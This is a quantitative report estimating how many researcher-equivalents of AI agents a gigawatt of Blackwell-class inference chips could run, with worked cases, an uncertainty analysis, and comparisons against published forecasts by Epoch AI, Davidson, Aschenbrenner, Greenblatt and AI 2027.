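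Forethought found the five interviewees through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before agents could do much research, so the answers are guesses about a situation nobody had seen.

### Ways around a shortage of chips

Better judgment could get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments and expresses the skill as a compute multiplier, so that better choices count as extra chips. It estimates that the multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo assumes about 8 points. At *TasteVal*'s rate, a gain of about 15 points would make up for having a tenth as many chips.

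Researchers could also choose work that needs few chips. Forethought's interviewees mentioned better prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). They also said that coding time usually limits small experiments, so fast copies could run many more of them. But some methods work only at large scale. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

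*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. The paper models an economy in which higher output also funds more research, so its result is weak evidence about a single site with a fixed supply of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could measure the trade-off by giving teams random amounts of labor and computing and comparing their progress, with AI agents in place of people to lower the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

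## The count for one gigawatt, worked through

A gigawatt of Blackwell chips running a model the size of Kimi K3 does the work of roughly 225,000 human researchers, if an hour of research takes 280,000 output tokens. The estimate ranges from 1,500 with unfavorable values for the formula's factors to 31 million with favorable ones.

### Three cases

All three cases assume that each stream runs at about 50 tokens per second and serves long agent sessions, with inputs of around 100,000 tokens, mostly from the cache. For the middle case, T comes from tests of Kimi K3, the open model used here to stand in for the largest closed models. These tests gave 18,100 output tokens per second per megawatt on GB200 chips. On GB300 chips, the run that MLCommons verified gave 24,000, and vLLM's test gave about 41,000. The middle case uses 25,000.

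The low case assumes GB200 chips and a model that takes twice as much energy per token as Kimi K3. The high case uses 300,000, about what Kimi K3 reached on Vera Rubin in provisional results and what the smaller DeepSeek V4 Pro reached on GB300.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power P, megawatts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model and chips | Twice Kimi K3's energy per token, GB200 | Kimi K3 size, GB300 | Kimi K3 on Vera Rubin, or DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 |
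| Speed s, tokens per second | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| T(s), output tokens per second per megawatt | 9,000 | 25,000 | 300,000 |
| Load factor U | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Output of the site, tokens per second | 2.7 million | 17.5 million | 258 million |
| Streams n | 54,000 | 350,000 | 5.2 million |
| r, tokens per researcher-hour | 6.7 million | 280,000 | 30,000 |
| Researcher-equivalents N | 1,500 | 225,000 | 31 million |

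In the middle case, r is 78 tokens per second, so a stream running at 50 tokens per second does 0.64 of a researcher's work, and 350,000 streams do the work of 225,000 researchers. An agent session keeps about half a stream busy, so the site would have around 600,000 sessions open at once. Over a week, the site would do the work of about 950,000 people with 40-hour jobs.

The number of streams varies about 100-fold between the low and high cases, while N varies 20,000-fold. It takes 37 streams to match one researcher in the low case, whereas one stream matches six researchers in the high case.

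### The middle case with fast streams

On the GB200 curve for Kimi K3, raising the speed of each stream from 50 to 150 tokens per second cuts throughput to 27% of its original level. The same cut would lower the middle T from 25,000 to 6,800. The site would then generate 4.8 million tokens per second across 32,000 streams, and N would be 61,000.

Each of those streams does the work of 1.9 researchers. Once the penalty for duplicated work is counted, the faster fleet does more research than the slower one only if λ is below about 0.46.

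### Starting from AgentPerf and from Epoch AI's rack

With U and r at their middle values, N for one gigawatt is nine times T, so measuring T is enough to find the count.

AgentPerf's figure of 27,100 agents per facility megawatt comes to 27 million per gigawatt. Those agents ran at either 20 or 30 tokens per second. Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt of chip power at 20 tokens per second, and NVIDIA reports 61,400 at 30. Both work out to about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt of chip power, so the two figures probably describe two speeds on the flat part of the same curve. T is then at most 810,000 tokens per second per facility megawatt at either speed.

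Epoch AI's rack model gives a T of 3.0 million for Kimi K2.6 with 8,000 input tokens per request. The table shows the steps from each starting point down to the middle case.

| Starting point and adjustments | T | N |
|---|---|---|
| **AgentPerf:** DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents writing nonstop | 810,000 | 7.3 million |
| Agents write half the time | 400,000 | 3.6 million |
| AgentX sessions, with inputs nearly five times as long | 290,000 | 2.6 million |
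| Kimi K3 instead of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41,000 | 370,000 |
| **Epoch AI:** Kimi K2.6, 8,000 input tokens | 3.0 million | 27 million |
| 25,000 input tokens | 890,000 | 8.0 million |
| Lowered to match benchmark results | 160,000 | 1.4 million |
| Model that takes 3.75 times as much energy per token | 42,000 | 380,000 |

The first AgentPerf count is about a quarter of the first Epoch AI count, mostly because of context length. AgentPerf's requests average about 27,000 input tokens, and Epoch AI's model gives a count of 8.0 million at 25,000 tokens, close to AgentPerf's 7.3 million. The two agree partly by luck, because some of the Epoch AI model's assumptions offset each other. It processes all the input from scratch, which lowers its count, but it also assumes a smaller AI model and a much larger batch than the benchmarks have shown, which raises it.

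Epoch AI's rack also uses GB200 chips, while AgentPerf's uses GB300. SemiAnalysis found that GB300 has up to 2.83 times the throughput of GB200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, because each chip has 50% more memory, which leaves room for more requests.

Both calculations give about 40,000, and the middle case is lower only because it is based on the verified run. Newer AgentPerf results need to be converted to output tokens before they are used here, because Artificial Analysis now reports total throughput.

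### Which factor moves the answer most

Each row below changes one factor and leaves the others at their middle values, where N is 225,000.

| Factor | Unfavorable value | N | Favorable value | N | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per researcher-hour r | 6.7 million | 9,400 | 30,000 | 2.1 million | 220 |
| Model size | Twice Kimi K3's energy per token | 110,000 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 million | 14 |
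| Context and caching | 80% of input cached | 49,000 | Sessions as short as AgentPerf's | 450,000 | 9 |
| Per-stream speed s | 150 | 61,000 | 30 | 310,000 | 5 |
| Load factor U | 0.3 | 96,000 | 0.86 | 276,000 | 3 |

The model-size row uses vLLM's tests, in which a GB300 chip processed seven times as many tokens on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on Kimi K3. The caching row uses the median DeepSeek V4 Pro request from AgentX. If the cache supplies 80% of the input instead of 96%, the chips do 4.6 times as much arithmetic for the same output. Context length would matter far more without caching, as in Epoch AI's fortyfold range.

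### Combining the uncertainties

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add:

log N = log P + log T(s) + log U − log r

If the errors in the factors are independent, they partly cancel. The combined error on the log scale, d, is the square root of the sum of the squared individual errors:

d = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + ...)

The favorable value of r, for example, raises N 9.3-fold, which is 0.97 on a base-10 log scale. Speed is left out because the operator chooses it. The upward errors for r, model size, caching and load, in that order, combine to

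√(0.97² + 0.85² + 0.30² + 0.09²) = 1.33

or a factor of 21. The downward errors combine to

√(1.38² + 0.30² + 0.66² + 0.37²) = 1.60

or a factor of 40. The range for N is therefore about 5,600 to 4.7 million. It is narrower than the range between the low and high cases, which set several factors to their worst or best values at once.

Most of the remaining uncertainty in the count comes from r. If r were known exactly, the range would narrow to between 34,000 and 1.8 million. Knowing U exactly would hardly change the range.

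The individual ranges are judgments based on a handful of measurements, so the resulting range is not a 90% confidence interval. The errors may not be independent. A larger model lowers T but may also need fewer tokens for the same work, which would make the true range narrower. The range also applies only to Blackwell chips. If the provisional Kimi K3 result for Vera Rubin holds up, the whole range would be about 12 times as high for a site full of those racks.

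### What the gigawatt would earn

Prices provide a check that doesn't depend on r. With AgentX's mix of input and output, a million output tokens and the input that goes with them cost about $110 at Claude Opus 5's list prices. The middle site produces 1.5 trillion output tokens a day, worth $166 million, or about $61 billion a year.

At OpenAI's October median of $2,400 per researcher per day, that would pay for the agent use of about 69,000 human researchers year-round, or about 100,000 if they used agents only on 250 working days a year.

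Using the average instead of the median gives a much lower count. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes use of "up to $23,000 a day", which is the 90th percentile, not the maximum. If spending follows a log-normal distribution with this median and 90th percentile, the average is about $11,000 a day, and the gigawatt would supply about 15,000 researchers.

These people are users of the agents, and N does not count them. At $110 per million, $2,400 buys 22 million output tokens. At r = 280,000 tokens per hour, that covers 78 hours of research, or 9.7 eight-hour days. A researcher-equivalent running around the clock does three eight-hour days of work per day, so 69,000 people, each using 9.7 eight-hour days of research per day, keep 225,000 researcher-equivalents busy.

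The two counts match because both start from the same 17.5 million tokens per second. Three comparisons of their assumptions with what labs actually pay and get suggest that the middle N is too high.

The site's revenue looks too large for its costs. A gigawatt of GB200 chips costs about $8.7 billion a year at $1.86 per chip-hour, and the site would earn seven times that. At the 50% gross margin that Epoch AI guesses for OpenAI, revenue would be about $17 billion. Either margins on agent traffic are much higher than 50%, or the labs' models need more computing per token than Kimi K3. If computing per token explains the whole difference, the site produces 3.5 times fewer tokens and N is about 64,000.

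OpenAI's October figures also imply that its agents cost at least $570 each per workday, or $71 an hour, while an AgentX session that writes 29 tokens per second would cost about $11 an hour at Opus 5 prices. OpenAI may use models with higher list prices, pay for faster service, send longer inputs, or leave some subagents out of its running time. Any part of the gap that comes from higher margins or uncounted agents doesn't affect N. If the whole gap comes from more computing per agent, T is about six times lower and N is about 36,000.

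The largest discrepancy is in how much work the tokens produce. In OpenAI's survey, the median answer implied that agents add about two-thirds of a researcher per person, or 5.3 hours of work a day. If 22 million tokens produce 5.3 hours of work, r is 4.1 million tokens per hour and N is about 15,000. Using the average spending instead of the median lowers N to about 3,300.

Several things could explain such heavy use for so little measured gain. Researchers may pay nothing for their tokens and use them until reading the results is no longer worth their time. Much of the use is also routine. Between January and August, tokens used for technical help and for monitoring runs grew notably at OpenAI, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. Survey respondents may also have undervalued agents or refused on principle to trade away colleagues.

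The price data therefore don't fully match the middle case. They fit within the combined range, but they are more consistent with a count in the tens of thousands than one in the hundreds of thousands.

### The power drawn by 10,000 agents

The formula can also be used to calculate the power needed for a given number of agents. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for its Navier–Stokes proof. At 35 tokens per second each, they would write 350,000 tokens per second. With the middle value of T, that takes 14 megawatts at full load. At a load factor of 0.7, it takes 20 megawatts, or 2% of the gigawatt.

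Drawing 14 megawatts for 88 hours uses about 1,200 megawatt-hours, which would cost around $100,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same tokens would cost about $12 million at the list prices used above.

The 10,000-agent project would have fit easily on a one-gigawatt site, with room for at least several others like it. Its agents would have needed less than half a megawatt in total if each used as little computing as an AgentPerf agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro. They would have needed only 140 megawatts even if OpenAI's unreleased model took ten times as much energy per token as Kimi K3.

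At the middle value of r, the 10,000 agents equal 4,500 researchers. The guesses about how long people would have needed gave 2,300 and 45 researchers. The lower figure is one reason to take the high values of r seriously.

### How the count changes over time

Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model at a fixed context length grows 3.4 times a year. Arithmetic capacity grows at the same rate and will limit output in the long run, because memory bandwidth grows faster, at 4.1 times a year. Most of this growth comes from installing more chips, which doesn't change what one gigawatt can do.

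By a rough estimate from chip specifications, a Vera Rubin chip has 2.8 times the arithmetic capacity and 1.3 times the memory bandwidth of a GB200 per watt of facility power. The two generations are roughly two years apart, so arithmetic capacity per watt grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year and bandwidth per watt by about 1.2. The rest of Epoch AI's 3.4-fold annual growth, a factor of 2 to 3, comes from more chips and more power.

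Benchmarks often show much larger gains per megawatt than these. NVIDIA reports that GB300 produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the older H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and roughly 80 times as much on Kimi K3. An older test with fixed request lengths showed a gain of up to 40 times on DeepSeek R1. The gains are largest where the older chips can barely hold the model, and the provisional twelvefold gain for Vera Rubin on Kimi K3 probably has a similar cause. An operator gets such a gain only once, when the model first fits, so it is a poor basis for an annual growth rate.

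Better software can raise the count without new chips. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that gain applied fully to serving, a gigawatt of the same chips running a model as capable as today's would go from 225,000 researcher-equivalents to about 1.35 million in a year. Replacing the chips as well, for a further gain of 1.7 times a year, would bring the count to about 2.3 million.

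Prices for some capabilities have fallen faster. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* compares GPT-4 with GPT-4o mini, which came a year and a half later and was roughly as capable and about 100 times cheaper. That is a price drop of about 20 times a year, though the essay notes that the example was chosen because it is striking.

Labs may use these gains for larger models, which lower T again, or for more tokens on each problem, which raises r, rather than for more copies. The essay argues that AI may first match top experts by using a lot of inference on each task, so the first count at that level could be small. If a new capability needed ten times the middle r, the gigawatt would supply 22,500 researcher-equivalents at first. A year later, a sixfold software gain would raise that to 135,000, though by then a different model would probably be the strongest.

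Growing use can lower the price-based count faster than efficiency gains raise it. Emberson finds in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that researchers' use, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. At the mid-August median of a little over $600 a day, the middle site could have supplied nearly 280,000 researchers. By October, the same output could supply 69,000.

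## Published counts and why they differ

Published head counts, converted to the same units, range from about 130 researcher-equivalents per gigawatt to about 110 million. Most start from a number of chips or a budget, so converting them requires two assumptions.

Published counts differ partly because they assume different amounts of power per chip. Forecasters usually count chips in H100-equivalents, which measure arithmetic capacity relative to one H100. AI 2027 assumes 1.3 kilowatts of facility power per H100-equivalent for 2023, 1 kilowatt for 2024 and 550 watts for 2027. In a worked example, Epoch AI uses 1.5 kilowatts per H100, counted at the computing equipment. The conversions below use 1 kilowatt, or a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, unless an estimate gives its own figure.

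The other is working hours, because a count of people who work 8 hours every day is three times N for the same fleet.

### Counts from tokens and prices

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to 300 million. Epoch assumed that OpenAI had 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference and estimated how many tokens they produce per day in two ways. Dividing the operations the chips can perform in a day by the operations needed per GPT-5 token gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens. Multiplying 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each, then adding a quarter for business use, gave 20 trillion.

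The median was 19 trillion tokens a day. At the speed of human thought, that is the work of 80 million people. At GPT-5's token use on software tasks, it is the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two results into an estimate of 7 million.

Those chips draw about 480 megawatts, and a third of 7 million is 2.3 million, so N is 4.9 million per gigawatt, 22 times the middle case of 225,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate implies an r of about 340,000, slightly above the middle value of r, so r doesn't explain the gap.

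The difference is in throughput. Epoch AI's figures imply 460,000 tokens per second per megawatt, compared with 17,500 in the middle case after applying the load factor. Chat requests are much shorter than agent sessions, and the 19 trillion tokens may include input. If eight of every nine were input tokens, and the tokens per task were all output, N would fall to about 540,000 per gigawatt.

Milkweed used prices instead. In METR's tests, about $80 of tokens did 13 hours of human work, or $6 per hour. That was half the hourly price of an H100 on Amazon's cloud, so one H100 did the work of two people. At that rate, the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 could replace 8 million workers, or 2 million per gigawatt. Those 8 million are under 1% of the world's billion knowledge workers.

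That result depends heavily on the rental price. At $1.86 an hour for a GB200, $6 pays for 3.2 chip-hours rather than half of one, and a gigawatt supports only about 166,000 researchers. If half the token price is the lab's margin, the figure doubles to about 330,000, so with 2026 chip prices Milkweed's method gives a result close to the middle case. The method covers only tasks that the models completed.

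Ryan Greenblatt reached a far lower number in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. Greenblatt assumed that the first AI to match top experts would cost $3,000 an hour, ten times as much as a person. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing in 2024, and tripling that each year gives $15 million an hour in 2027, enough to run 5,000 of these AIs at once. Multiplying by 4, because AIs work more hours than people, gives 20,000 human-equivalents.

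The spending forecast looks reasonable so far. Greenblatt's growth rate puts OpenAI's spending at about $5 million an hour in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 million an hour, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

A gigawatt of GB200 chips costs about $1 million an hour, so $15 million an hour corresponds to 15 gigawatts and N is about 330 per gigawatt. At the middle site's cost per token, $3,000 an hour per researcher buys about 190 million output tokens, 28 times the high value of r. The tenfold cost is an assumption about a period of scarcity that Greenblatt thought might last three months or less. If the count then grew 50-fold a year, it would reach a million within a year.

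### Counting brains

The brain-FLOP method divides a fleet's arithmetic per second by an estimate of the human brain's, without counting tokens. The usual figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ operations per second, comes from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that this much arithmetic would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, which might be very hard to create.

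Epoch AI attributes 10²⁵ operations a day to OpenAI's inference chips. The method converts this to 116,000 workers, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI calls this about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is only 70. It falls to 20 when both estimates count the same hours.

The brain method gives about 240,000 researchers per gigawatt, almost the same as the middle case, but the agreement is a coincidence. If a model needed ten times as many tokens for the same research, N would fall tenfold and the brain count would not change. Assuming 10¹⁴ operations per second for the brain, as some forecasters prefer, would raise the brain count tenfold.

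A brain count also misses gains from better software and memory. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so agent capacity per unit of arithmetic rose about 1.8-fold.

### The training-compute argument

Older counts start from the chips that trained the model. A developer that can afford to train a large model, the argument goes, can run a very large number of copies of it on the same chips:

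1. Under the Chinchilla rule, a guideline for splitting a training budget between model size and data, a model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter.
2. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, because the chips must also calculate how to change the weights.
3. Training a model with p parameters therefore takes as much arithmetic as generating 60p tokens.
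4. In the time that training took, the same chips could generate 60p tokens.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the computing power used to train it. He assumed the model had about 500 billion parameters, which made training it equivalent to generating 30 trillion tokens. Over the 10 million seconds (about four months) of training, that is 3 million tokens per second, or 300,000 copies writing 10 tokens per second each. He expected each later generation to have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which gave 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

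The table adds the power each cluster would need, assuming that its chips reach 40% of their peak arithmetic speed during training.

| Parameters | Training operations | Copies | Cluster power | Copies per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 3 × 10²⁵ | 300,000 | 7.5 megawatts | 40 million |
| 5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ | 3 million | 750 megawatts | 4 million |
| 50 trillion | 3 × 10²⁹ | 30 million | 75 gigawatts | 400,000 |

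The number of copies grows in proportion to the model's size, but the cluster grows with the square of that size, so each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the copies per gigawatt to a tenth. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, far fewer than Davidson assumed.

Lukas Finnveden, writing soon after GPT-4's release, used the argument to set a minimum for token output. A cluster that trains a model using a lot of compute can also run many copies of it, while a model that needs little training compute leaves most of the world's chips free to run it. Finnveden assumed that a quarter of the world's AI chips, about 10²¹ operations per second, would run the model. On that assumption, the world could always generate at least 23 million tokens per second from any model it had enough compute to train, or roughly 500,000 streams at 50 tokens per second.

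Those chips equal about a million H100s, or one gigawatt, and the middle site produces 17.5 million tokens per second. The calculation contains two errors that offset each other. It assumes a model with about 16 trillion parameters, which is what the Chinchilla rule gives for a year of training on that many chips. That is several times the size of Kimi K3, so it lowers the token count. The calculation also assumes the chips run at full arithmetic speed, while the Kimi K2.6 rack described earlier reaches about 8% of that speed, so this assumption raises the count.

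Finnveden noted that 23 million tokens per second far exceeds the number of human AI researchers, so AI could overtake them while each token is still worth much less than a second of a researcher's time. The middle value of r, 78 tokens for each second of research, is consistent with this.

Leopold Aschenbrenner instead bases his forecast of 100 million human-equivalents on chip and token prices, although he uses the Chinchilla rule to support one assumption. His calculation, in the footnotes to "II. From AGI to Superintelligence" in *Situational Awareness*, assumes a 2027 fleet of tens of millions of A100-equivalents at $1 an hour each. At GPT-4 Turbo's price of $30 per million tokens, the fleet would generate about a trillion tokens an hour. Aschenbrenner takes human thought to be 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which gives about 170 million people. He rounds this to 200 million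 and reserves half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million.

A trillion tokens an hour implies about 30 million A100s. An A100 has about a third of an H100's arithmetic capacity, so the fleet would take about 10 gigawatts, which makes N 17 million per gigawatt. The fleet would produce 28 million tokens per second per gigawatt, only 1.6 times the middle site's output. Nearly all the difference in N therefore comes from r, which is 47 times as high in the middle case. His assumption that frontier prices would stay roughly flat has held up, since Claude Opus 5 costs $25 per million output tokens.

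Aschenbrenner was also too optimistic about speed. He expected to exchange the 100 million copies for about a million running at 100 times human speed, based on Jacob Steinhardt's estimate that one copy running k² times as fast can replace k³ copies. Under that rule, each 1% increase in speed reduces throughput by 0.5%. On the Kimi K3 curve, it reduces throughput by about 1%.

### Where the argument weakens

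When models reason at length, the number of tokens they generate no longer tracks how much work they do. If the first expert-level AI takes as much compute to run as Greenblatt assumed, the chips used to train it could run few copies of it.

The argument also includes only the arithmetic for output. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro request worked through earlier, the input took more than eight times as much arithmetic as the output, even with a cache hit.

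A lab also cannot give every training chip to its automated researchers. AI 2027 projected that a leading company in 2027 would use 6% of its computing to run research agents, up to 35% for experiments and 20% to 30% for training runs.

Other changes raise the count. AI 2027 projected that by 2027 at least 90% of the computing in training runs would go to post-training, which refines an existing model. A model that gets more training for its size than the Chinchilla rule prescribes takes less computing to run than the rule implies. A lab with a model that could do any remote job could also outbid other users for most of the world's chips, so its own training cluster need not limit the count.

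*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) relies on a weaker version of the claim, that soon after AI can automate AI research, labs could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. At the middle count, one gigawatt runs the equivalent of more than 20 times the roughly 10,000 people who work at frontier labs. At the low count of 1,500, a lab would need several gigawatts to match that workforce.

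### Four methods, one million-fold range

The 2024 essay on counting AGIs (AI systems that can do virtually any professional's work) applied several methods to the same forecasts of computing power. It used four rates for human speed, from 1.16 tokens per second for typing to 13.3 for a generous total of thinking, reading and writing. The table converts its results for about 2030, again assuming that training chips reach 40% of peak.

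| Method | Count | Power | Count per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of running a model grows in proportion to its training cost, at GPT-3's ratio | 7,800 to 90,000 | 58 gigawatts | 130 to 1,600 |
| The cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion | 55 gigawatts | 110 million |
| Brain arithmetic | 22 million | 55 gigawatts | 400,000 |
| Tokens per chip, for a model 100 times GPT-4's size | 20 to 225 million | 102 gigawatts | 190,000 to 2.2 million |

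The first two rows differ by a factor of at least 70,000 because they make opposite assumptions about the cost of running better models. The first assumes that by 2030 each token will cost about 600,000 times as much as GPT-3's. The second assumes that a lab can train a model with 9,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 and run it at the same price per token. More efficient chips would raise the count in every row, by a factor of about 1.8 at AI 2027's figure of 550 watts.

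The essay then allows that an AI token may accomplish only a tenth to a ten-thousandth as much as a human one, which would lower the counts by the same factor. This adjustment serves the same purpose as r. Measured against the human reading speed of 5.3 tokens per second, the middle value of r makes an AI token worth about 0.07 human tokens.

### Copies and speed in AI 2027

AI 2027 states copies and speed separately:

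| | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 230 | 430 |
| H100-equivalents used | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Power at 550 watts each | 220 megawatts | 550 megawatts |
| N per gigawatt, at 13.3 tokens per second of human thought | 24 million | 35 million |

The forecast's summary gives the million copies at 50 times human speed mentioned earlier as its higher figure for the end of the year.

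These numbers depend on a chip that AI 2027 expected labs to design for themselves, with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth. A model of 10 trillion parameters takes 5 terabytes at 4 bits per weight. About 11 terabytes are left for the KV cache, enough for 440 requests of 20,000 tokens each. Each step reads all 16 terabytes and generates one token per request, so each request gets 45 tokens per second.

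The 4,000 such chips planned for early 2027 could therefore generate 79 million tokens per second if each copy runs at 45 tokens per second. In the forecast, they would still generate 69 million at 230 per copy. This fivefold gain in speed per copy reduces total output by only 13%, while a fivefold gain on GB200 chips reduced Kimi K3's output by about 80%. The forecast's curve left out much of the delay from communication between chips, and it assumed 20,000 tokens of context, less than a quarter of the median AgentX request to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

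Revisions since then have mostly changed the forecast date of an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if it meant losing all its human software engineers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly again.

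Head counts also matter less in the revised model. Its λ for coders is about 0.5, so 600,000 copies write code only about 775 times as fast as one, and it treats labor and computing for experiments as slight complements.

### From labor to gigawatts

The energy model on the Effective Altruism Forum runs the calculation in reverse. It starts with an amount of human work and estimates the electricity that AI would need to do it:

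| Step | Central value | Result per eight-hour workday |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, including input | 12 million | |
| Price per million tokens | $1.40 | $17 |
| Share of price spent on serving | 60% | $10 |
| Share of serving cost spent on electricity | 12% | $1.20 |
| Electricity price | $0.06 per kilowatt-hour | 20 kilowatt-hours |

In the model, doing the work of a billion people takes about 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, around 15% of the world's electricity. Each worker uses 20 kilowatt-hours over eight hours, or 2.5 kilowatts, so a gigawatt supports 400,000 workers.

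This count is close to the middle case because two large differences in the inputs nearly cancel. The model's prices imply 6 joules for each token of any kind, compared with about 0.18 joules in the vLLM test of Kimi K3. At AgentX's output share, its 12 million tokens a day work out to about 11,000 output tokens an hour, a twenty-fifth of the middle r.

An earlier version of the model assumed 140 million tokens a day at $5 per million. Its author lowered both figures after seeing SemiAnalysis' data on real agent work. With the other inputs unchanged, the earlier values would give only about 10,000 workers per gigawatt.

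### The counts side by side

| Estimate | Published figure | Power | N per gigawatt | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 300,000 copies | 7.5 megawatts | 40 million | A small model with no long input |
| AI 2027, early 2027 | 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second | 220 megawatts | 24 million | A forecast chip that loses little output at high speed |
| Finnveden | 23 million tokens per second | 1 gigawatt | 23 million, if one token equals one second of work | The value of a token |
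| Aschenbrenner | 200 million, before reserving chips for experiments | 10 gigawatts | 17 million | 6,000 tokens per human hour |
| Epoch AI, tokens | 7 million | 480 megawatts | 4.9 million | High throughput from short requests |
| Milkweed | 8 million | 4 gigawatts | 2 million | The price of an H100-hour |
| Energy model | 1 billion workers | 570 gigawatts | 400,000 | The link from token prices to electricity |
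| Epoch AI, brain arithmetic | 100,000 | 480 megawatts | 240,000 | 10¹⁵ operations per second for a brain |
| Greenblatt | 20,000 | 15 gigawatts | 330 | AI that costs ten times as much as a person |
| 2024 essay on AGIs | 7,800 to 6.1 billion | 55 to 58 gigawatts | 130 to 110 million | How running costs grow with training costs |

With the middle value of r, Aschenbrenner's count would be about 360,000 and Finnveden's about 300,000, because their estimates of output are within a factor of two of the middle site's.

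Epoch AI, AI 2027 and Davidson's GPT-4 calculation put output at 310 to 460 million tokens per second per gigawatt, which would still give 4 to 6 million automated researchers at the middle value of r. Epoch AI's later rack model reaches that output for Kimi K2.6 only when requests are much shorter than a research agent's.
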